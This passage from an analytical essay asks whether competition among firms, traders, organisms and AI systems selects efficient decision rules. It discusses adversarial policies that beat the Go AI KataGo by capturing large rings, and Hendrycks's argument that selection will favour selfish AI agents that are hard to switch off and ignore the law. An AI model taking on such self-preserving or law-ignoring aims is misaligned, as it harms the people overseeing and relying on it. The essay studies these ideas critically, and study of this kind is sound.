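Selection therefore lets us predict a good deal even if the agents have no foresight, but it also makes success weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss no longer leads. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and after a thousand years (with heirs taking over) about a dozen. A firm that has lasted a century may likewise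 have survived by chance, and we cannot judge whether it did until we know how many firms started.

Alchian also insisted that a firm only needs to be better than its actual competitors. In a race, the fastest runner wins even if everybody is loafing. Instrumental efficiency instead compares an agent with the best plan an observer can think of. If no firm in an industry has tried that plan, competition cannot favour it, and the winner may be far from efficient.

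Others drew a stronger conclusion, which *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), an economics survey, traces to Milton Friedman. In 1953 he held that natural selection helps to validate the hypothesis of profit maximisation. Stephen Enke had argued in 1951 that where firms compete actively, only those that come close to the optimum will survive in the long run, so economists can predict as if every firm knew how to reach it. Writers on AI expect something very similar from competition between AI systems. Economists have since tested the argument with formal models, and whether it holds depends on what "success" means when outcomes are uncertain.

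### A favourable bet

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly on heads with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, doubling the stake with each win and losing it with each loss. If the gambler stakes everything each time, expected wealth grows by 20% a round, faster than under any other rule. After ten rounds it is about 6.2 times the starting amount. But this average combines a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times the starting amount with a 99.4% chance of holding nothing.

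Now let the gambler stake a fraction $f$ of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by $1+f$ and a loss by $1-f$. Over many rounds, about 60% of the bets win, so wealth grows at an average logarithmic rate of

$$G(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f)$$

This is highest where $0.6/(1+f) = 0.4/(1-f)$, which gives $f = 0.2$. The Kelly rule is to stake the fraction that makes wealth grow fastest in this sense.

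| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Typical growth per round in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin |

Competition favours decision rules that survive and grow, and these need not be the rules that maximise what the agent values. For example, a gambler who values only expected money is right to stake everything on each favourable bet. Nobody can name a plan with higher expected wealth, so the gambler is instrumentally efficient relative to every observer. Yet after a few rounds almost all such gamblers are ruined, and the money belongs to those who stake 20%.

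The example assumes that everyone who follows a rule shares the same luck. Suppose instead that a thousand programs each stake everything on a separate coin flip, and that winners split into two copies while losers disappear. About 600 will win, leaving about 1,200 copies, so the number of programs following the rule grows by about 20% a round. Selection favours the highest expected return when risks are independent, but the highest logarithmic growth when one event hits every carrier of a rule at once. Copies of a single AI model that all react to the same event in the same way would be closer to the lone gambler.

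### Firms that serve their owners and go bankrupt

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found a similar conflict in firms. They define a profit-maximising firm as one that maximises its expected total dividends, with later dividends discounted. In their model, each extra dollar of capital earns less than the one before. Beyond a certain level, a dollar is worth more to the owners as a dividend than as capital, so the firm pays out everything above that level. Because its capital can't build up past that level, a run of losses is certain to use it up in finite time, and the firm fails.

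In a simplified version, a firm gains one unit of capital in 60% of years, loses one in the other 40%, and pays out anything above ten units. In any ten years, it has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing every year, which would wipe out its capital, and this chance never shrinks. If the firm starts with ten units and keeps all its earnings instead, its reserve tends to grow, and it has a 98% chance of lasting for ever. Such a firm would be a poor investment because it never pays dividends, but Dutta and Radner show that a firm can also have some chance of lasting for ever while paying dividends at a steady rate below its average earnings.

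Such firms can raise money as long as investors will accept less than the highest return any firm could offer. If new firms are varied enough, after a long time practically all the survivors will not be profit maximisers, even if new ones keep arriving. Dutta and Radner conclude that profit maximisers are the least likely to survive, the opposite of what Friedman claimed.

How much this matters in practice depends on how long it takes. The firm with a limit of ten units lasts about 800 years on average, and much else will have changed by then. With a limit of five units, it lasts about 74 years on average. The result matters in practice when the reserves owners want to hold are small compared with the swings in earnings.

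Firms can also outlast their rivals by harming them. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* considers firms with market power, whose decisions affect the profits of others. If such a firm gives up \$1 of profit in a way that costs each rival \$2, an observer could name a plan that would earn it more. But the firm has gained \$1 relative to each rival, and selection acts on relative position.

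Early models of selection among firms held prices fixed, so one type of firm was always the most profitable and came to dominate. But prices change as some firms grow and others shrink, and a different type may then become the most profitable. Blume and Easley's survey summarises their 2002 work, which showed that the economy may therefore never settle down and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

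### Which traders survive

Financial markets are the best case for the claim that competition selects good decision rules. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) model a market in which either A or B happens each day, with fixed probabilities. Traders can buy two securities, one paying \$1 if A happens and the other \$1 if B happens. They all save the same fraction of their wealth and divide it between the securities in proportion to how likely they think each event is. The price of each security then equals the average of the traders' beliefs about that event, weighted by their wealth.

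Suppose the true probability of A is 60%. One trader believes this, another believes 50%, and they start with equal wealth, so the security for A costs 55 cents. The ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's is multiplied by $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$ if A happens and by $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$ if B happens. A gambler who stakes 20% on the coin faces the same factors, so the first trader gains on the second by about 2% a day. Eventually the first trader owns nearly everything and the price of A approaches 60 cents.

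The traders' shares of wealth change exactly as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, would change the probabilities of competing theories. In this sense the market learns even though no trader changes their beliefs. But it can learn only what some trader already believes. If the trader closest to the truth thinks that A has a probability of 58%, the price will settle at 58 cents.

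In a more general model, traders can differ in their attitudes to risk and in their patience. Patience enters as a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the weight that a trader gives to consumption tomorrow relative to consumption today. Let $q_e$ be the true probability of event $e$ and $b_e$ the probability that the trader assigns to it. The trader's survival index is

$$J = \ln \beta - \sum_e q_e \ln\frac{q_e}{b_e}$$

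The sum measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth and is zero if they are exactly right. Any trader whose index is lower than another trader's will eventually consume almost nothing.

Patience can therefore make up for error. For the trader who believes 50%, the sum is 0.020. Suppose this trader has a discount factor of 0.98, and the one with correct beliefs has a discount factor of 0.95. The difference in patience is $\ln(0.98/0.95) = 0.031$, which is larger than 0.020, so the trader with correct beliefs vanishes and the price settles at the wrong value. That trader wasted nothing, because spending early is the best plan for an impatient person.

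When patience is equal, the results support the traditional view. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that if at least some traders in a market have correct beliefs, then every trader who survives has correct beliefs, once differences in discount factors are set aside. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of economies and to traders who learn. Other things equal, the market favours traders who update by Bayes' rule, provided that they did not rule out the truth at the start. Blume and Easley's 1992 model, by contrast, assumed that everyone saves by the same rule. In that model, traders who maximised the expected logarithm of their wealth ended up owning everything, but if nobody did this, the traders with the best predictions did not necessarily win.

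In these later models, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives. This is consistent with the fate of the gambler who staked everything, because the models exclude such gamblers by assumption. Every trader in them values the last bit of consumption too highly to risk having nothing in any event the trader thinks possible.

Markets also have to be complete, which means that traders can buy a security for every event that matters to them. In an incomplete market, the result can fail. Traders who are too optimistic about an asset may push its price so high that saving looks unattractive to everyone else. Traders with correct beliefs then sensibly spend more and save less, and so they eventually disappear from the market. Real markets are far from complete, and few other kinds of competition between agents come close to meeting this condition.

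### Animals that seem to choose badly

Biological selection spreads lineages, so it can favour choices that look irrational in the individuals we observe. *Fruit of Preterition* describes a tribe that can live in one of two places. In the gardens, each member leaves an average of ten descendants in 99% of generations, but everybody dies in the other 1%. On the heath, each member always leaves 1.1. The gardens offer nine times as many descendants on average, but a tribe that stays there has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. After twenty generations the population will probably be full of garden dwellers, but much later only heath dwellers will remain.

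In biology, bet-hedging is a strategy that gives up average success to lower the risk to the lineage. It can explain choices that are plainly wrong for the individual making them. The essay mentions experiments in which people repeatedly predict the toss of a biased coin. If 70% of tosses come up heads, people call heads about 70% of the time and are right 58% of the time. They would be right 70% of the time if they always called heads.

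Now suppose that the weather replaces the coin. In each generation, there is a 70% chance that only the early-hatching insects survive and a 30% chance that only the late-hatching ones do. Every survivor leaves two offspring. A lineage in which all the insects hatch early dies out the first time the weather favours late hatching. A lineage in which a fraction $h$ hatches early grows at an average logarithmic rate of $0.7\ln(2h) + 0.3\ln(2(1-h))$, which is highest when $h$ is 0.7. Selection thus favours a lineage whose members "call heads" 70% of the time. This calculation doesn't show whether people do the same in a laboratory for this reason.

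Choices can also look inconsistent because the observer doesn't see what they depend on. Suppose a bird needs ten grams of food to survive the night and has time to visit one more patch. One patch always yields three grams. The other yields six grams a third of the time and otherwise nothing, so it is worse on average. A bird that has already eaten eight grams should choose the reliable patch. A bird that has eaten only five would starve if it did the same, so it should take the gamble. An observer who recorded only the choices would see the preference reverse for no apparent reason and might report a violation of expected utility theory, even though each choice gives the bird its best chance of survival.

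The hungry bird is efficient at surviving, which is its goal, but the observer mistakenly thinks its goal is food. By contrast, selection causes some insects to hatch late, which makes them less likely to survive than their siblings. If we take survival as these insects' goal, then selection has made them inefficient.

### Mistakes that nobody profits from correcting

In his Arbital page about efficiency, Yudkowsky contrasts share prices with company policies. Hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10% change in the price of a large company's shares over the next month. Anyone who could would get rich by trading the shares, and their trades would move the price towards its correct value. But a share price often jumps when a company dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other policy that many investors had known for years to be a mistake. The mistake persisted because those investors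 could not make money by correcting it.

Yudkowsky offers no data for this, but the mechanism is sound. An investor who thinks a company is badly run can sell its shares, which lowers the price but doesn't change how the company is run. The main exception is a takeover, in which the buyer can fix the mistake and keep the gain. But takeovers are expensive, so mistakes that cost less than the takeover will remain. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of their main model and say that including them may or may not change their results much.

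A commenter on the same page wondered why no company had adopted better decision-making methods, such as internal prediction markets, and beaten its rivals with them. The commenter expected companies to keep trying until one succeeded, even if the change made things harder at first. Alchian's race suggests that this may not have happened because a company under no threat from better-run rivals can carry on as it is.

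Some organisations even have inconsistency built in. Bales gives the example of a board with three members who vote on three options.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the board's are circular, like the taxi passenger's. Democracies can cycle in a similar way as one government replaces another. Bales infers that being exploitable does these institutions little harm, or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. He calls the argument "handwavey", and it shows only that competition has not removed the possibility of a cycle.

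A board whose majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X can probably avoid being exploited by outsiders, because boards seldom vote on the same three options in turn and outsiders cannot make them do so. But the chair can determine the outcome by setting the order of the votes. If the board votes on X against Y and then puts the winner against Z, the result is Z. Starting with Y against Z gives X, and starting with Z against X gives Y. The inconsistency therefore gives the chair more power, but the company may lose nothing that its competitors could profit from.

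*Fruit of Preterition* gives a biological reason why conflict inside a group can last. Suppose a variant has an advantage $s$ over other members of its group but harms the group $r$ times as much. Selection among members favours the variant if $s$ is at least $1/N_m$, where $N_m$ is the number of members. Selection among groups is too weak to remove it if $rs$ is below $1/N_g$, where $N_g$ is the number of groups. With a million bacteria living in a thousand hosts, and a harm twice as large as the gain, any advantage between one in a million and one in 2,000 can spread and persist. Because there are fewer groups than members, selection has less power to make a group coherent than to make its members look after themselves. This is a rough calculation from a toy model, and companies don't reproduce as organisms do, but they are also far fewer than the people and departments that compete inside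 them.

### When coherent agents exploit the rest

So far, the losses from inconsistency have arisen by accident or have been too small to matter. *Agency and Coherence*, a short essay that its author labels "spitballing", claims that the pressure increases once some agents are coherent. It starts with a population of replicators with random reflexes. Some turn situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A, wasting their effort. Others never double back, and selection favours them where their reflexes lead to something that improves their fitness. At this stage, incoherent replicators meet traps only by chance, but coherent agents will look for them and use them as a source of resources, as the money pumps of the previous section would allow.

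Whether exploitation selects more strongly for coherence as coherent agents become more common depends on where the losses go. Suppose agents meet at random, and whenever a coherent agent meets an incoherent one, it takes 5 points of fitness from the other. When 10% of the population is coherent, a coherent agent gains 4.5 points on average and an incoherent one loses 0.5. When 90% is coherent, a coherent agent gains 0.5 and an incoherent one loses 4.5. The gap is 5 points in both cases, so exploitation helps coherent agents spread, but the pressure does not grow as they become more common.

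The gap between the two types does grow with the share of coherent agents if exploitation destroys some of what the victim loses. If the victim loses 5 points and the exploiter keeps only 1, the gap is 1.4 points when 10% of the population is coherent and 4.6 points when 90% is. Under this assumption, the essay is right that a population of coherent agents is more dangerous for an incoherent agent.

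A commenter on the essay objected that coherence also takes time. For example, one agent might never err and take one unit of time per step, while another errs on 1% of its steps but takes only 0.99 units. On tasks of up to 68 steps, the faster agent will more likely than not make no errors and so finish first. The commenter accepted that exploitation could change the outcome, but only if coherent agents can first become established.

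In the example with the 5 points, if coherence carries a penalty of 2 points, coherent agents do worse than the rest while they make up less than 25% of the population, and better once they exceed that share. A few coherent newcomers would therefore die out, while a group above the threshold would take over. Competition alone might leave a population incoherent indefinitely, unless chance, deliberate design or a change in the penalty puts the coherent share above the threshold.

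*Agency and Coherence* applies the argument to machine learning, where a model usually trains alone, without an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. The pressure towards coherence should therefore be weaker than it would be with such opponents, though the essay adds that enough training could make up for this.

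## Self-play as competition inside training

Self-play brings competition into training by giving the model an opponent that can exploit its mistakes. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters after every batch of games, so the competition changes the agent itself rather than which agents become more common, as in markets and natural selection. If competition makes agents efficient anywhere, it should do so in self-play.

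### How self-play works

For a game with two players, training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy plays many games against a copy of itself or an earlier version.
2. The rules determine who won each game. The winner usually receives a reward of 1 and the loser a reward of −1.
3. Gradient descent makes the winner's actions more likely and the loser's less likely.
4. The updated policy goes back to step 1, where its opponent has usually improved too.

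In self-play, a model faces an opponent of its own skill, whether it is a beginner or an expert. What it learns depends partly on details of the algorithm, such as how it handles games that favour one side. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, there are no draws, and the player who moves first wins 70% of the time. That player's average reward is then 0.4. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a self-play system for language models, subtracts each side's average from its result, so a win for the first player counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on maths problems fell from 35% to 12%.

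Self-play removes a weakness by training the policy against opponents that exploit it. If the policy defends badly against some line of play, an opponent that happens to try that line wins, so gradient descent makes the line more common. The bad defence then loses more games, so gradient descent makes it rarer.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Practical forms can instead cycle through strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. Playing against older versions of the policy helps prevent this, because a new policy still has to beat them.

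A weakness can also survive because no opponent tries the line of play that exposes it. If the opponent has a one in a billion chance of trying it in each game, there is a 90% chance that it never comes up in 100 million games. Using a copy as the opponent makes this worse. If the policy wrongly judges a position to be safe, so does its copy, which then has no reason to attack there.

### Hide-and-seek

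Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) reported a well-known demonstration of self-play in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move during the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither team received a reward for touching the boxes or ramps.

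At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to use a ramp to climb in. About 10 million games later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building their shelter.

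The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride it across the arena to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. The hiders responded by locking every box before building. At the fourth stage, the researchers apparently could not think of a better plan for the seekers, so by our definition the seekers were already close to efficient relative to them when self-play found a better plan.

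For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents without competition, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. When the reward counted only the positions of boxes, a single agent moved around and pushed boxes often. When it also counted properties such as rotation and speed, the agent moved the boxes much less, because there were many easier ways to reach a new situation. The researchers had to specify what was interesting to get interesting behaviour from this reward, whereas in hide-and-seek the boxes mattered because they helped a team win.

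This comparison changed the reward as well as removing the rival, so it shows only that competition worked better than one particular substitute. The skills also transferred poorly. The researchers trained the agents further on each of five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. Agents from hide-and-seek did slightly better on three of the tasks than curious agents and agents trained from scratch. They did slightly worse than curious agents at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, even though they had already built shelters in hundreds of millions of games, so what they had learned about shelters was apparently tied to the game.

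### Go programs that lose to weak players

The Go program KataGo is a good test of how far self-play can remove weaknesses. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. During self-play, the network learns to imitate the moves the search selects and to predict who will win. By 2022 it had trained for the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one V100, a data-centre chip, and with a moderate amount of search it was far stronger than any human.

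Wang and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. Training started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

The adversary first learned to win by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

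A new adversary, trained against the corrected program, found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Using 4,096 steps of search per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, KataGo lost 97% of 1,000 games. With ten million steps, which take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer, it still lost 36 games out of 50. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

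Yet the adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but human amateurs beat the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary wins because KataGo badly misjudges large rings. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and often the estimate fell only one move before the capture. A copy of KataGo would presumably have misjudged the same rings, so neither side had much reason to attack one in millions of games between copies. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help.

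KataGo is therefore not efficient relative to humans across the whole game of Go. In these positions, an amateur can see that the ring is in danger and name a better move. In ordinary games, KataGo still makes hardly any mistakes that a human could point out, but an opponent looking for mistakes will find far more of them than ordinary games would suggest.

The weakness also survived competition outside training, where KataGo, like the competitors in Alchian's race, only had to beat the opponents it met. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

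### How the defences fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which an attack on a ring was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except for a few games against versions that used almost no search. After further training, the adversary used a slight variation on the same attack to win 47% of games against one of the improved versions at 4,096 steps of search.

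In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again after KataGo had trained on many more such positions. They also tested two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, instead of the convolutional network KataGo uses.

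| Defended program | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row gives the result of an adversary trained against that defence. The 91% came from an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. All the other adversaries attacked rings. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096.

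The transformer program loses in the same way as the convolutional ones, which suggests that the inductive bias of convolution is not the only cause. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points on the board, so it might have learned a local rule for judging whether stones are safe that fails on large rings, but a transformer does not have this structure. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a network that combines both designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. They suspect that self-play is to blame, since an opponent with the same strength and the same way of thinking discourages exploration. However, they did not train a comparable program without self-play, and they accept that the problem may lie with deep learning in general.

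I find the nine rounds more informative because in them KataGo did have a rival that searched for its weaknesses. The final version beat nearly every earlier adversary in most games, but lost to new ones that attacked rings of a slightly different shape. A human novice who learns to defend one ring can defend the others. KataGo seems to have learned something narrower from the same examples, closer to a set of context-specific heuristics than to a general rule. Inductive bias determined what the network learned from the examples that competition supplied.

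A longer contest might still succeed. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them, so finding attacks more efficiently would allow more rounds. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a varied population of opponents. But competition that only makes a program very strong does not reliably remove weaknesses that its opponents do not look for.

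### Language models that play themselves

Researchers also use self-play on simple games to train language models, hoping to improve their general reasoning. In 2024, a system called SPAG used a single word game. Liu and colleagues used noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker, and a negotiation game. The same model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. They tested the model on eight sets of questions in maths, science and general knowledge, none of which appeared in the games.

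Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, from 34.0% to 44.5%. The model reached 39.7% when it was instead trained to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model. Models that already had more training gained much less. One rose from 23.9% to 25.9% and another from 60.4% to 61.8%.

The researchers think the model picked up general habits of reasoning. Late in training, it worked through separate cases in 72% of the games they classified and in 71% of its solutions to maths problems. Calculating expected values transferred less well, appearing in 78% of the games but 28% of the solutions.

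Some of the improvement may come from learning to follow the rules or to give answers in the right form. Before training, the model won 17.5% of games of noughts and crosses against one of Google's Gemini models, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. A model that does worse than random play is probably making these basic errors, which most kinds of training would correct, including self-play. An instruction-tuned model included for comparison won 57.6% of games across six types of game, almost as many as the self-play model's 59.5%.

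The transfer has also been hard to reproduce. Liu and colleagues reported that training raised the model's score on AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems, from 42.4% to 61.6%. When Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the same code on the same model in *Stratagem*, the score fell from 50% before training to 45% after. The set is small, so the drop could be chance, but the result is still far below the reported gain of 19 points.

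Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding a model only for winning also reinforces rules that are useless outside the game, such as "King beats Queen". In their version, GPT-4 rates how abstract the model's reasoning in a game is, and the training algorithm multiplies the result of the game by this rating. A separate bonus rewards reasoning that develops over the course of the game. With both changes, the model scored 60% on AMC-23. If this holds up, the change to the training objective improved the transfer, since the rival was the same as before.

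### Programs that evolve against each other

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. The model writes programs and proposes changes to them, and an algorithm keeps the changes that work. The model's parameters stay the same, so competition selects among programs, much as it selected among prompts in the simulated market described earlier.

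They first evolved a separate program against each of 294 opponents written by humans. Evolving against one fixed opponent produced specialists. Together, the programs could beat or draw with 96% of the opponents, but on average each program could do so against only 28%.

In the main experiment, each round evolved a new program to beat the winners of earlier rounds. Over 96 separate runs, the programs got better on average against human opponents they had never faced. Programs from different runs also became more alike in how well they did against each opponent, but not in their code. The researchers compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. They stress that the effect is weak and shows up only in averages over many runs, not in every run.

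Rock-paper-scissors patterns were common when each program had to beat only the previous winner, and there were 77% fewer when each had to beat up to ten earlier winners. Having to beat more past winners thus makes it harder to win with a trick that works only on the latest one.

The experiment had no control condition without opponents, since even the specialists evolved against a fixed one. The later programs also faced more varied opponents and benefited from more search in total, because each round could build on earlier winners. Either difference might have made them more general, even if no opponent had adapted to them.

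### What changes besides the rival

These experiments share a confound. Adding a rival to training also changes which situations the learner meets and how difficult they are. Suppose our warehouse robot trains alongside a second robot that earns reward by blocking its way with shelves. The first robot will probably get better at getting round obstacles. But it might improve just as much if a programmer moved the shelves at random, or made the layout harder each time the robot mastered it. Networks can also learn to plan in puzzles that have no opponent.

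Difficulty matters because a learner gets no information from games that it always wins or always loses. If it wins a share $p$ of its games and there are no draws, the variance of its reward is

$$4p(1-p)$$

This is 1 when the learner wins half its games and 0 when it wins none or all of them. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against a fixed Gemini model. Early on, their model won 0% of games against Gemini, so it could learn almost nothing from winning and losing. Under self-play it won about half its games from the start. This advantage comes from having an opponent of the right strength, and a teacher could provide the same advantage by choosing suitable exercises.

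Difficulty does not explain everything. Late in training, the model won 62.5% of games against Gemini, so the variance in outcomes was 0.94, almost as high as in self-play. Yet its reasoning scores were no longer improving as much. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had found ways to exploit a fixed opponent, which self-play would have prevented. That may be right, but a fixed opponent also produces less varied games, and variety can help even without competition. In hide-and-seek, fewer stages of strategy appeared when Baker and colleagues made the arena less random, even though the teams were still competing.

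Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how much each ingredient contributes. In *GameSmith*, they had a language model write 26 new games and produced hundreds of variants. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's games, then trained it by self-play. The table gives its average score on 13 sets of reasoning questions.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
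| None | 45.5% |
| Imitating the larger model on reasoning tasks other than games | 60.8% |
| Imitating the larger model's play in the original three games | 60.6% |
| Imitating the larger model's play in the full set of games | 62.5% |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9% |

Imitating a better model accounts for most of the improvement, and imitation helps almost as much when the material contains no games. Self-play adds 2.4 points of the 19.4-point total gain. It might have added more if it had come first, when the model had more to learn. But we cannot credit the 2.4 points to the opponent alone, because the self-play stage also gave the model extra training and replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. Isolating the opponent's effect would require a control that gives another model equally varied and difficult tasks and the same amount of reinforcement learning, but no opponent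 that adapts to it.

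## Competition among AI developers and among deployed agents

In self-play, AI systems compete during training, but most competition between them takes place outside it. Companies and governments choose which systems to build, buy and copy, and their choices determine which designs are still in use a few years later. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this process is a form of natural selection and will probably favour AI systems that act against human interests.

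### Hendrycks's argument

Natural selection does not require genes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, relies on variation, inheritance and unequal success, three conditions he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Selection among decision rules has the same conditions.

Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. They will differ because armies, companies and private users will adapt them to different needs. They will resemble their predecessors because developers modify existing systems, and even those who train a new model from scratch reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before. Some systems will spread more than others because buyers prefer them and rival developers imitate them. Hendrycks compares this to competition among web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft replaced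 it with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

The next premise is that competition removes much of people's choice about how much to delegate to AI. Suppose a company's AI system has written good advertisements for a year under close supervision. The company can save money by letting it plan the next campaign alone, and a rival that keeps paying supervisors falls behind. Over time, companies hand over larger responsibilities, including controlling bank accounts and hiring staff.

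According to Hendrycks, being useful helps a system spread, but so do merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining influence or resources. Weak constraints also help, because an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option that a law-abiding agent has, and some others.

He concludes that the most influential AI agents will be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A few careful developers cannot prevent this, because others will build less restrained agents that outcompete theirs. Only coordination strong enough to suspend the competition could prevent it.

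Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by self-play and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but its reasoning is much harder to follow. Language models later acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. This history supports the claim that developers give up transparency for performance, but it gives little support to the claim about selfishness. These systems spread because they worked better, and none of them did anything to preserve itself.

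### Selfishness and efficiency

A system can be selfish in Hendrycks's sense and still be inefficient. For example, a mediocre accounting program could outlast better products because a company has connected it to all its other software and would need a year to replace it. A program that finds the cheapest delivery routes and can be switched off by anyone may be efficient without being selfish.

The argument about weak constraints also concerns something other than efficiency. Let $S$ be the set of all plans and $L$ the lawful ones among them. Since $L$ is part of $S$,

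$$\max_{s \in S} \mathbb{E}[\text{profit}(s)] \;\ge\; \max_{s \in L} \mathbb{E}[\text{profit}(s)]$$

An agent that ignores the law can earn at least as much as one that obeys it, if both plan equally well and profit includes any fines. But an agent that wants lawful profit loses nothing it values when it rejects an unlawful plan, and it is efficient if nobody can name a better lawful plan than the one it chose. If competition replaces this agent with one that ignores the law, the replacement has a different goal and may be no more efficient.

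An AI can be "efficient" in the everyday sense without being instrumentally efficient. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, describes hypothetical AI managers that lay off thousands of workers and see themselves as just being "efficient". That description fits if the owner cares only about profit, but if the owner would rather earn less and keep the staff, an observer can easily name a plan that serves the owner better.

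Hendrycks's premises support the narrower conclusion that if buyers can tell which systems waste less on the tasks they pay for, those systems will spread and developers will imitate them. This doesn't require any system to promote its own survival. Most objections to Hendrycks don't affect this conclusion, because they are about what buyers want and assume that buyers get more of it.

### A model in which buyers do the selecting

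The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, complains that Hendrycks draws an extreme conclusion from verbal arguments, although evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models. He wants a model in which people reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubts that this selection favours ruthlessness, since most people don't look for ruthless employees, but he allows that it depends on the context.

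People should also be able to offer AI systems contracts, as an employer does. In economic theory, an agent that doesn't mind risk will work as hard as its employer wants if it keeps the gains from extra effort and bears the losses. An agent that dislikes risk needs a steadier wage and will do less, but usually still does a fair amount. If it did nothing, people would stop investing in it. Such contracts are hard to apply to current systems, because a contract only motivates an agent that wants the payment.

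Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, have since built a model with Cowen's first feature. It contains lineages of AI systems, such as model families, each made up of many running copies. In every cycle of training and deployment, each copy either helps humans, which costs it a share $c$ of its resources, or spends everything on making more copies. Humans can reward the copies that help. They recognise them with accuracy $a$, so a helpful copy receives the reward with probability $a$ and an unhelpful one with probability $1-a$. If the reward is worth a share $B$ of a copy's normal output, selection favours lineages that always help when $a$ is above one half and

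$$(2a-1)\,B \;\ge\; c$$

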